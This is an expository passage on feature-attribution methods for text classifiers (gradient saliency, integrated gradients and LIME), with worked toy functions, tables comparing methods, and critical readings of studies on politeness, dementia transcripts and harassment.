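How to combine the scores of word pieces depends on the reduction. With gradient times input, adding is consistent with the derivation, because replacing all the pieces with zeros changes the tangent's prediction by the sum of their scores. There is no such rule for norms. Suppose a network splits "charismatic" into three pieces with L2 norms of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.70, their maximum 0.50 and their average 0.23, while the norm of the three concatenated gradients is √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01)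 ≈ 0.52. An unsplit word with a norm of 0.60 would rank below "charismatic" by the sum and above it by the other three. Adding norms favours words with many pieces, which are often rare, while averaging puts them at a disadvantage. The norm of the concatenated gradients at least keeps the meaning of the L2 norm, since it estimates the largest change from moving all the pieces a fixed total distance.

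### The sentiment heat maps

Li and colleagues' heat maps for their sentiment examples have a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 embedding dimensions, so they did not have to choose how to reduce each word's values to a single score. They compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which correctly classified 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% of test sentences as positive or negative.

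For "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest derivatives at "hate". The contrast with the other words was weakest in the plain network and strongest in the bidirectional LSTM, where their values were close to zero. In "I hate the movie I saw last night", the plain network also had large derivatives for words unrelated to sentiment. "Hate" still stood out in all three networks, even though it was seven or eight processing steps from the output. Li and colleagues attribute the sharper focus of the LSTMs to their gates.

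The networks differed more on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The large derivatives were in the first clause for the LSTM, and at both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" for the bidirectional LSTM. For the plain network, they were in the second clause, although its very negative rating of the sentence must have come from the first. A reader of this heat map would wrongly conclude that the network had overlooked "hate".

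Li and colleagues considered whether the first clause had small derivatives because gradients shrink as they pass back through many steps. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because the network had evidently used the clause. But a network can carry information forward and still have a small gradient at the words that supplied it. Ding and Koehn suspect that a similar weakening of gradients explains why saliency worked less well for their recurrent models than for a transformer on passages of several hundred words.

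The absolute values in the heat map may add to the confusion. "Interesting" could have large derivatives because changing it would make the sentence less negative. The map would then correctly show that the prediction is sensitive to the word, but not that the word counts against it.

This example also weakens the comparison between architectures. The evidence that LSTMs filter out irrelevant words better is their more concentrated derivatives, but in the plain network the size of the derivatives did not match what the network relied on. The LSTMs' higher accuracy is consistent with better filtering, but three sentences that all contain "hate" can't establish it.

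### Saturation and interaction

Two small functions show how a correctly computed gradient can differ from a word's contribution. In both, an input is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose a review contains "wonderful" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the highest possible score. The score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each x is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. With both words present, the sum is 2, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though removing both words would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this example to illustrate saturation, where an input has already had its full effect and the function is flat. Removing one word at a time does not reveal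 the effect either, because the other word keeps the output at 1. An analyst has to remove both, as LIME does in some of its random samples.

Max-pooling has a similar effect. If a filter scores 5.0 for one phrase and 4.9 for another, its gradient goes entirely to the first phrase, even though max-pooling would still output 4.9 from the second if the first were missing.

In Li and colleagues' plain network, the hidden units use tanh, which flattens as its output nears −1 or 1. Suppose the word "hate" pushes a unit's sum from 0 to −3. The activation falls from 0 to −0.995, but the slope at −3 is only about 0.01, so the tangent gives an estimated change of only about 0.03. This could explain the small derivatives in the first clause, but Li and colleagues did not test it. The softmax also flattens at high probabilities, but this would not explain the small derivatives, because it shrinks every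 word's gradient by the same factor.

The second function describes negation: f(g, n) = g − 2gn, where g stands for "good" and n for "not". The output is 1 with "good" alone, 0 with "not" alone, and −1 with both. The gradient is 1 − 2n for g and −2g for n, so at (1, 1) the gradients are −1 and −2. These values match the effect of removing each word, since removing "good" from "not good" raises the output from −1 to 0, and removing "not" raises it to 1. However, the two scores add up to −3, while the two words together change the output by only −1, because each score includes the effect of the combination and the sum counts it twice.

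The gradients also don't show that "not" and "good" interact. The function 2 − g − 2n has the same output and gradients at (1, 1), but in it "good" lowers the score in every context. A heat map of "not good" would be identical for both functions. To tell them apart, the analyst has to try another input, such as "good" without "not", where the gradient for "good" is 1 in the first function and still −1 in the second. The same applies to the sentence with "though", where the effect of "the plot is interesting" on the network's rating depended on the clause before it.

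### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to address saturation. If an input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, they require that feature to get a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

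Their method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂S/∂x_i at the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with the baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the line, so each word gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. This property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general. For text, the analyst adds up the scores of all the dimensions of a word. Completeness also justifies adding the scores of word pieces.

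A computer approximates the average with a finite number of points. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each word then gets 0.4, and the total is 0.8 when it should be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. They found that between 20 and 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. More points take more computation, since each needs its own backward pass. Points where the output is flat contribute nothing, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats saturation along the path as a problem for integrated gradients itself.

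Gradient times input can also exaggerate an input's contribution, and integrated gradients correct this. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.1 its output is 0.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1 because it multiplies the whole input by the local slope of 1, even though the slope is 0 below x = 10. At x = 9.9 the score is 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give scores of 0.1 at x = 10.1 and 0 at x = 9.9.

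Interactions remain a problem. For g − 2gn, the result depends on the baseline:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with neither word | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline "good" | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline "not" | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With neither word in the baseline, the gradient for "good" falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the line and averages 0. "Good" therefore gets no credit, although "not" would have no effect without it. With "good" as the baseline, only "not" is added, so it gets the whole change of −2. All three rows for integrated gradients satisfy completeness, and each compares the phrase with a different baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

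For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zero vectors. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero represents the extreme case of an unimportant word, though they concede that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. Bastings and colleagues list the average embedding and the vectors of special tokens for unknown or masked words as alternatives. Whatever the baseline, the analyst should check that the classifier's output for it is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. If a sentiment classifier rates the baseline as 90% positive, the saliency scores for a review that it also rates as 90% positive must add up to zero, however many positive words the review contains.

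The choice between probability and logit also matters more with integrated gradients. In a two-class network, the factor p(1 − p) changes along the path from the baseline, so integrated gradients of the probability give more weight to points where the classifier is undecided. The probability and the logit difference can therefore rank the words of a text differently.

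## How LIME explains a prediction and where it disagrees with gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores the words of a text without computing gradients. It deletes words at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and designed it to work with any classifier, including random forests, which have no useful gradients.

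One example in the LIME paper was a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### From masked texts to word scores

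To explain one prediction, LIME goes through five steps:

1. List the distinct words in the text.
2. Pick at random how many words to remove, then pick that many words at random and delete every occurrence of each. Repeat this to get a few thousand shortened texts.
3. Run each shortened text through the classifier and record the probability of the class to explain.
4. Give each shortened text a weight that is smaller the more words are missing.
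5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present. Its coefficients are the word scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the result as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here x is the text, f(x) is the classifier's probability for the class, and G is the set of linear models that could serve as the explanation. L measures how badly a model g reproduces f on texts close to x, and π_x defines what counts as close. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the model g with the lowest total. For L, they use a weighted sum of squared errors:

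L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is the text with some words removed, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. The penalty Ω is zero for a model that uses at most K words and infinite for any other. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select K words with the lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights of those words by least squares.

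The function π_x is known as the kernel. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the one in the standard software, where the weight depends only on s, the share of distinct words that are missing:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s))² / 2ν²)

The default kernel width ν is 0.25, which is set as 25 in the software because the software multiplies distances by 100. For the four-word sentence "could you please help?", a version with one word missing gets a weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 with two words missing, 0.14 with three and 0.0003 with all four.

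### The two small functions again

LIME's scores are easy to work out by hand for the two functions that showed how gradients can mislead. The first, min(1, x₁ + x₂), describes a review in which either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for the highest score. In the second, g − 2gn, g and n indicate whether "good" and "not" are present. Each function has only four possible maskings. If all four have equal weight, a word's least-squares coefficient is the average output with the word present minus the average output with it absent.

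LIME's coefficient for each word here is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "wonderful", the outputs are 1 and 1 with the word and 0 and 1 without it, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Superb" also gets 0.5, while the gradient was 0 for both words. For "good", the outputs are 1 and −1 with the word and 0 and 0 without it, so the coefficient is 0, compared with a gradient of −1. For "not", the outputs are 0 and −1 with the word and 0 and 1 without it, so the coefficient is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, compared with a gradient of −2.

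| Words kept | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Linear fit | g − 2gn | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only "wonderful" / only "good" | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only "superb" / only "not" | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | −1 | −0.5 |

The scores differ because a gradient measures how a very small change to the text as it stands would affect the output, while LIME averages the effect of deleting a word over many versions of the text. Most of those versions lack other words too. In the first function, LIME's sample includes texts with only one of the two words left to delete. In the second, "good" raises the output by 1 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. LIME averages these effects to 0, while the gradient reflects only the decrease. LIME can therefore give a score of 0 to a word with large effects that cancel out.

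Like gradients, LIME's scores don't show interactions between words, because the linear model has no terms for combinations of words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring the error of the fit on the sampled texts and showing it to the user with the scores.

The kernel can also change LIME's coefficients. If it gives almost no weight to the version with neither word, a linear model with two coefficients and a constant can match the other three outputs exactly. The coefficients are then 0 and 0 for the first function, and −1 for "good" and −2 for "not" in the second. These are the effects of removing one word from the full text, and in both functions they equal the gradients. So part of the disagreement between LIME and gradients comes from how much weight LIME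 gives to versions far from the original text.

Equal weights are a simplification. LIME picks the number of deletions first, so it produces many nearly complete and nearly empty texts. But for long texts with a wide kernel, the results of Mardaoui and Garreau lead to the same scores as the hand calculation. They prove that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. By their formulas, a function that equals 1 only when one particular word is present gives that word a score of 1, and a function that equals 1 only when two words are both present gives each about 0.5. "Good" therefore gets 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and "not" gets −2 × 0.5 = −1.

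Mardaoui and Garreau also tested a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The same approximation gives "food" about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. The ranking is sensible because "food" alone makes the rule output 1, while the other two words do so only together.

The table also shows that LIME's linear models can be inaccurate on the full text, the input they are supposed to explain. They predict 1.25 and −0.5 for it, while the true outputs are 1 and −1. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found this mismatch systematically in experiments on classification and regression tasks. They propose linear explanations that must reproduce the classifier's output at the explained input exactly and use no more than a set number of features. LIME sometimes had a lower average error on the sampled inputs, which they attribute to LIME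 not having to match the output at the explained input.

### When LIME and gradients agree

Most of the reasons for disagreement disappear if the classifier is linear. Mardaoui and Garreau analyzed a linear classifier that represents a text by TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. With a wide kernel, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the classifier and its TF-IDF value.

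A word's weight is the gradient and its TF-IDF value is the input, so LIME's score is gradient times input multiplied by a constant, and the two methods rank the words the same way. The constant exceeds 1 because the classifier rescales every TF-IDF vector to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. Any large disagreement over such a classifier would point to too few samples, an unsuitable kernel or a mistake in the code.

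The two methods often disagree on real networks, which are not linear. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared explanations of an LSTM trained on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words held the same position in both lists. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, regardless of position. Over all words, LIME's rankings had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

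KernelSHAP, another method that deletes words and fits a linear model, had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with the others. It differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the shortened texts, so methods that delete words can still produce different explanations. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found even lower agreement, with a correlation of 0.15 between LIME's rankings and those of a gradient-based method. That study examined models that write summaries, whose outputs are much more complex than a class probability.

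Disagreement may also depend on the text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME with four other methods, including gradient times input, on a transformer that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. The study took each method's 20 highest-ranked tokens and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two lists that share ten tokens score 10 / 30 = 0.33. Agreement was high in well-defined categories and fell sharply in the ambiguous category of general pathological conditions, where the classifier also made the most mistakes.

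An analyst could use low agreement between methods to find predictions that need a closer look. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the abstract may be full of obvious disease terms that every method finds easily, or the methods may share an error.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because each is correct relative to its own assumptions. LIME's main assumption is its choice of altered texts to represent the neighbourhood of the original. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices with the scores. An analyst can still prefer one method for a particular purpose. For example, a method that deletes words is the better choice for predicting what happens if a moderator removes one.

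### LIME, saliency and clustering compared

Karlekar and Bansal used all three methods on the same classifiers. The methods differ in what they need and in what they describe:

| | LIME | First-derivative saliency | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Class probabilities | Weights, for a backward pass | Hidden activations |
| Computation | About 5,000 forward passes per explained text | One forward and one backward pass per text | One forward pass for every text in the dataset, then k-means |
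| Sign | Yes | With gradient times input, but not with a norm | None |
| Randomness | Random deletions | None, once dropout is off | Random starting centres |
| Scope | One prediction | One prediction | A whole dataset |
| Unit | Distinct word | Each token in its position | Whole text |

The choice of method often depends on access to the classifier. A company that sells a classifier as an online service may return only probabilities, and then LIME is the only one of the three methods that an outsider can use. Its running time depends on the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop using 5,000 samples, but explaining a prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, in *PFLex*, consider thousands of passes impractical for large language models. They train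 a separate network to estimate all the word scores at once, but the analyst then has to check that network's errors too.

LIME gives a repeated word a single score. In "the acting is good but the plot is not good", it deletes both occurrences of "good" together, whereas saliency scores each occurrence separately and can give them different scores. LIME also works with whole words, so there are no word pieces to combine.

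Karlekar and Bansal write that saliency gives reasoning "based on the whole model", whereas LIME is faithful only locally. The backward pass does run through all the layers, while LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. But each of LIME's thousands of forward passes also runs through all the layers, so using the whole model doesn't make saliency less local.

The paper's saliency formula, ∂S_L(E)/∂E, is the derivative of the score for the true label L at the embeddings E of one text. The same word can have a different gradient in another text, as "good" does with and without "not". If anything, saliency is more local than LIME, because it describes an arbitrarily small region around the text, whereas LIME's sample includes texts with most of their words missing.

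To learn about the model as a whole, an analyst has to combine explanations of many texts. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME procedure selects a small set of texts whose explanations are representative and don't repeat one another. The same could be done with heat maps.

Unlike LIME and saliency, activation clustering compares whole texts, as Karlekar and Bansal point out, and gives no score to any word. An analyst who finds an interesting cluster can apply LIME or saliency to its members to look for the words behind it. But high scores for the same word across a cluster would show only that the predictions respond to that word. The texts may have been grouped together for another reason.

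### How stable the scores are

LIME's scores vary between runs because its deletions are random, whereas saliency always gives the same scores for the same network and text. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight, but Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues say its scores vary considerably between runs unless it uses more samples.

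A rough calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose each word is present in half of the samples, all samples have equal weight, and the linear model typically misses the classifier's probability by 0.2. The standard error of a coefficient is then about 2 × 0.2 / √n, where n is the number of samples, or 0.006 for 5,000 samples and 0.04 for 100. A word with a true coefficient of 0.30 will look important in either case. But if two words have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, LIME will put them in the wrong order in about 11% of runs with 5,000 samples and 43% of runs with 100. Analysts who use fewer samples to save time can still trust the top word if it is far ahead, but not the order of the words below it.

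Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, but their proof guarantees this only for enormous samples. The number it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. It also contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default kernel width. That number is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. In 100 runs with the default 5,000 samples, on texts with 29 and 35 distinct words, the scores came close to the predicted values. Those runs explained simple rules and linear models, which are much easier to fit than a neural network.

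Drawing more samples does not remove the effect of kernel width, because the scores settle on different values at different widths. In one text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. A user who kept the default of 0.25 would report that the word supported the prediction, and would get the same answer on every run. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, but an analyst can at least repeat the explanation at several widths and leave out any word whose sign changes.

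Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how the width affects the quality of the fit, on tables of numerical data only. For a simple classifier of wines, the typical error of LIME's linear model was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at the default width for tables. The classifier's outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the larger error makes the fit nearly worthless. A model made of several connected straight pieces reduced the error to 0.245 at that default width. LIME uses a different default for text, so these numbers don't apply to text classifiers, but an analyst can compute the same kind of error for one.

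LIME's scores can be wrong even when they are stable. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a finding by Camburu and colleagues that LIME and SHAP tend to rank a word that contributed nothing as the most relevant one. For this reason, analysts who build on LIME sometimes add safeguards. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system that uses LIME to find and mask offensive words in programmers' comments. It takes the top five words, rescales their scores and masks those above 0.5. In one comment, "stupid" got 1 after rescaling and "your" came next with 0.05. Because LIME can miss offensive words, the system also searches for known offensive patterns. The system could also mask harmless words. If the rescaling always gives the top word a 1, the system will mask that word even when its original score was close to zero.

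### Broken sentences and fluent replacements

LIME deletes words at random, which produces text that nobody would write. For example, "Could you please help?" may become "could please?", and a classifier trained on ordinary requests may not give a meaningful prediction for it. LIME still uses that prediction to explain how the classifier treats the original text. Gradients have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they measure the effect of shifting word embeddings slightly, and the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any word.

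The problem is worst when the label depends on whole phrases or on grammar. A classifier that judges whether a sentence is grammatical will probably reject nearly all shortened versions of an ungrammatical sentence, so the recorded probabilities hardly vary and the linear model has little to fit.

Several recent methods replace LIME's word deletion with other ways of altering the text. Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò (2025), in *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features*, generate altered texts from features that a model has learned without labels, so that the changes follow meaning more than individual words. *LLiMe* (2025), by Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, has a large language model write the neighbouring sentences, which can contain words that the original lacks. The procedure also ensures that these sentences cover all the classes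 involved. With ordinary LIME, a strongly positive review may stay positive in almost every shortened version, which leaves little information about where the classifier would change its prediction.

Free rewriting has its own drawback. If a paraphrase of "the movie was bad" changes the verb, the adjective and the tone together, the linear model can't separate their effects on the output. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps LIME's masks and has a language model fill only the gaps, leaving every other word unchanged and writing one text per mask. In half of the 20 texts, the language model tries to preserve the predicted label. In the other half, it tries to push the prediction towards another label, and it may not use synonyms of the important words it replaces, since changing "terrible" to "poor" would reveal little.

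They tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 correctly classified texts, 50 from each of three datasets, and compared the scores with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one:

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain) | Grammar (CoLA) |
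|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets. But on a second measure, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring words, integrated gradients did better on sentiment (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly better on hateful posts.

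Ordinary LIME scored 0.336 and 0.255, below the 0.5 that random scores would give, so it tended to rate the marked words lower than the rest. Mihaila and colleagues explain the grammar result by saying that broken sentences provide no signal, but a lack of signal would give about 0.5. The signs may instead have been reversed, which would happen if LIME had explained a fixed class such as "grammatical" for sentences that all had the opposite label. This would also fit the score of 0.510 on sentiment, where the sample had equal numbers of positive and negative texts and the errors would cancel out. Mihaila and colleagues also give the default kernel width as 0.75, which is not the default for text that Mardaoui and Garreau describe. The claimed improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are therefore doubtful, and the comparison with integrated gradients is more informative.

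Even a fair comparison of this kind would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. LIME-LLM may have an advantage in plausibility because it tends to mask words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and its replacements come from a language model that has learned which words people find negative. If a classifier relied on a shortcut such as a film's title, the method might seldom mask the title and would then have little evidence of the shortcut. The scores have a different meaning too, because replacing "great" with "terrible" measures the difference between the two words rather than the effect of removing "great". Also, 20 samples can't determine separate coefficients for 30 words unless the penalty term makes up for the missing information.

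The new methods need far fewer passes through the classifier, but they add calls to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, LIME-LLM made one call per text and took just under 58 minutes for all 150 texts, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe made 3,550 calls and took 11 hours, or more than four minutes per text. It also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Researchers studying harassment reports could have the same problem, which neither ordinary LIME nor a gradient would cause.

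## What three studies of politeness, dementia and harassment found

Mohit Bansal and his co-authors published the studies of politeness, dementia and harassment between 2016 and 2018. The politeness study used a CNN, and the other two used both CNNs and LSTMs. Transformers have since largely replaced both architectures. The studies still help us judge what clusters and heat maps can establish, because other researchers have studied the same dementia transcripts and harassment reports with other methods.

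### Politeness in online requests

Aubakirova and Bansal used requests from Wikipedia and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had released these requests in 2013 with politeness labels and a classifier that used features from politeness theory, such as thanking, greeting or asking a direct question. Aubakirova and Bansal trained a CNN on 1,523 Wikipedia requests, chose its settings using another 218 and tested it on 436. The CNN worked from the raw text, without a list of politeness strategies.

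| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Politeness features | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| Revised politeness features | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| CNN | 85.8% | 66.4% |

In the original study, which used a slightly different set-up, humans were 86.7% accurate on Wikipedia and 80.9% accurate on Stack Exchange. The network came close to that on Wikipedia but was far below it on Stack Exchange. Aubakirova and Bansal looked for patterns only in the Wikipedia data, so their clusters describe how the network behaved on the dataset it classified well.

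Many clusters matched known politeness strategies. Some units responded to gratitude, greetings or deference ("nice work so far on your rewrite"), which usually go with polite requests. Others responded to direct questions such as "what level warning is appropriate?", which people tend to rate as impolite. One unit responded to "thanks for", a more specific pattern than the strategies already listed.

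Two patterns were not on the old list of strategies. These were indefinite pronouns, as in "am i missing something here?", and punctuation such as "now???" or a row of dots. Requests with this punctuation had an average politeness score of −0.71, well below the −0.43 of the most negative strategy on the list. Requests with indefinite pronouns averaged only −0.13.

Aubakirova and Bansal also report that 62% of the requests with such punctuation were in the "top quartile". If this means the most polite quarter, it is hard to reconcile with their average score of −0.71. If scores in that quarter are positive, the other 38% of the requests would have to average below −1.87. The 62% may refer to the most impolite quarter instead, so it is weak evidence that the pattern is important.

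### Adding the new patterns to the old classifier

Aubakirova and Bansal then tested whether the new patterns could improve the feature-based classifier. They added one feature for indefinite pronouns and one for punctuation, and removed five older pronoun features, which had shown weaker activations and saliency in the network. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on Wikipedia and 0.5 points on Stack Exchange. They concluded that the new patterns partly explain the network's success.

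The patterns came from the training and development data and the accuracy from separate test requests, so the gain can't be the result of picking patterns that happened to fit the test set. However, the gain is small, at about five of 436 requests (1.2 points) and about three of 657 (0.5 points).

Aubakirova and Bansal don't report a significance test, and one can't be run from the totals alone because the result depends on how many predictions changed. If the revised classifier corrected five errors and introduced none, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If it corrected ten and introduced five, the figure would be 30%.

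About half of the gain came from removing the old pronoun features. The two new features therefore account for roughly 0.6 points on Wikipedia, or two or three requests. That is about a fifth of the network's 3.2-point lead over the original features. Removing features can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the network, because a classifier trained on 1,523 requests will give some weight to features that predict nothing, and these weights cause errors on new requests.

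Even a large gain would only show that the patterns predict the labels. If the network ignored repeated question marks, a feature for them would still help the old classifier, because people would rate "now???" as impolite. The test can also miss patterns that the network uses. The network might depend heavily on "thanks", but a second gratitude feature would hardly help a classifier that already has one.

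Comparing predictions on individual requests would test more directly whether the new patterns explain the network's lead. If they do, the revised classifier should correctly classify requests that the network got right and the old classifier got wrong, and those requests should contain indefinite pronouns or unusual punctuation. Aubakirova and Bansal report only totals, so the improvement may have come from other requests.

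The politeness study's heat maps give some support to the idea that the network responds to the new patterns. In a request with "am I missing something", the last two words had the most influence, and in an impolite request the first question marks did. In a polite request with "great", the question mark had no visible influence, so the network apparently doesn't treat every question mark alike. Because the heat maps use absolute values, they can't show whether a word supported the label. All the published ones are of correctly classified requests, so they also can't show when these patterns lead the network to the wrong label.

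### Dementia and the class balance

Karlekar and colleagues used DementiaBank, a collection of recorded and transcribed interviews with dementia patients and healthy controls. In its best-known task, participants describe a drawing of two children stealing cookies while their mother washes the dishes. The researchers split the transcripts into utterances and labeled each one with its speaker's diagnosis. A network with convolutional and LSTM layers classified 84.9% of the test utterances correctly from the words alone, and 91.1% when it also had part-of-speech tags.

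The class imbalance makes these results less impressive. Of the 14,362 utterances, 11,458 came from patients and 2,904 from controls. A classifier that labels every utterance "dementia" would be right 79.8% of the time, only 5.1 percentage points below the accuracy of the network without tags.

Karlekar and colleagues found that the network with tags classified nearly all patient utterances correctly but made more errors on control utterances. Controls produced 20.2% of the utterances, and 8.9% of all predictions were wrong, so if all the errors were on control utterances, the network misclassified about 44% of those utterances.

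Single utterances often contain too little information to tell the groups apart. Karlekar and colleagues examined a tenth of the misclassified control utterances. About 36% were short remarks such as "okay" or "oh my". The rest, such as "she's drying dishes", could have come from either group.

### Which group did which task

The two groups' transcripts also cover different tasks. According to TalkBank, the archive that hosts DementiaBank, both groups described pictures, but the transcripts of three other tasks come only from the dementia group. In these tasks, participants listed words in a category, retold a story or made sentences from given words.

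The transcript counts fit this description. Karlekar and colleagues had 243 transcripts from controls and 1,017 from patients. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026), which analyses the picture task, also gives 243 recordings for controls, but only 306 for patients. So the control transcripts very probably all come from the picture task, while about 700 of the patients' transcripts come from tasks with no control transcripts.

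A network trained on these data can classify many utterances correctly just by recognising the task, because every utterance from the other three tasks has the label "dementia". The controls produced about 12 utterances per transcript. If the patients' picture descriptions were equally long, they contributed roughly 3,660 utterances and the other tasks roughly 7,800.

Karlekar and colleagues don't report accuracy by task. If the network classified all 7,800 utterances from the other tasks correctly because it recognised the tasks, all its errors would be among the roughly 6,560 picture utterances. Its accuracy on these would then be only about 67% from words alone and 81% with tags, compared with 56% for always answering "dementia". If the network also made errors on the other tasks, it did better on the picture task than these estimates.

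Balagopalan and Novikova (2020), in *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features*, also classified single utterances but avoided the problem by using only picture descriptions. They explain that they left out the other tasks because only people with Alzheimer's disease had done them. Their fine-tuned BERT was 71% accurate, rising to 76% with added features for syntax and for words that name things in the picture. They selected different transcripts, so the comparison is not exact, but these figures are in the range of the estimate and well below 84.9% and 91.1%.

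### Speakers and diagnoses

Karlekar and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for development and testing. They treated each utterance as a separate sample and don't say whether they kept each speaker's utterances in the same set. If they split the utterances at random, practically every speaker would be in both the training and the test data, because the 312 speakers contributed 46 utterances each on average. The network could then raise its accuracy by learning the habits of particular speakers, which would not help with a new patient.

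Many participants also returned for several visits. According to the W3PHIAI workshop, which ran a challenge with these data in 2022, 10 of 99 controls later received a dementia-related diagnosis. Some utterances labelled "control" may therefore come from people in an early stage of the illness. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025) uses only each participant's last transcript, so that the text matches the diagnosis better.

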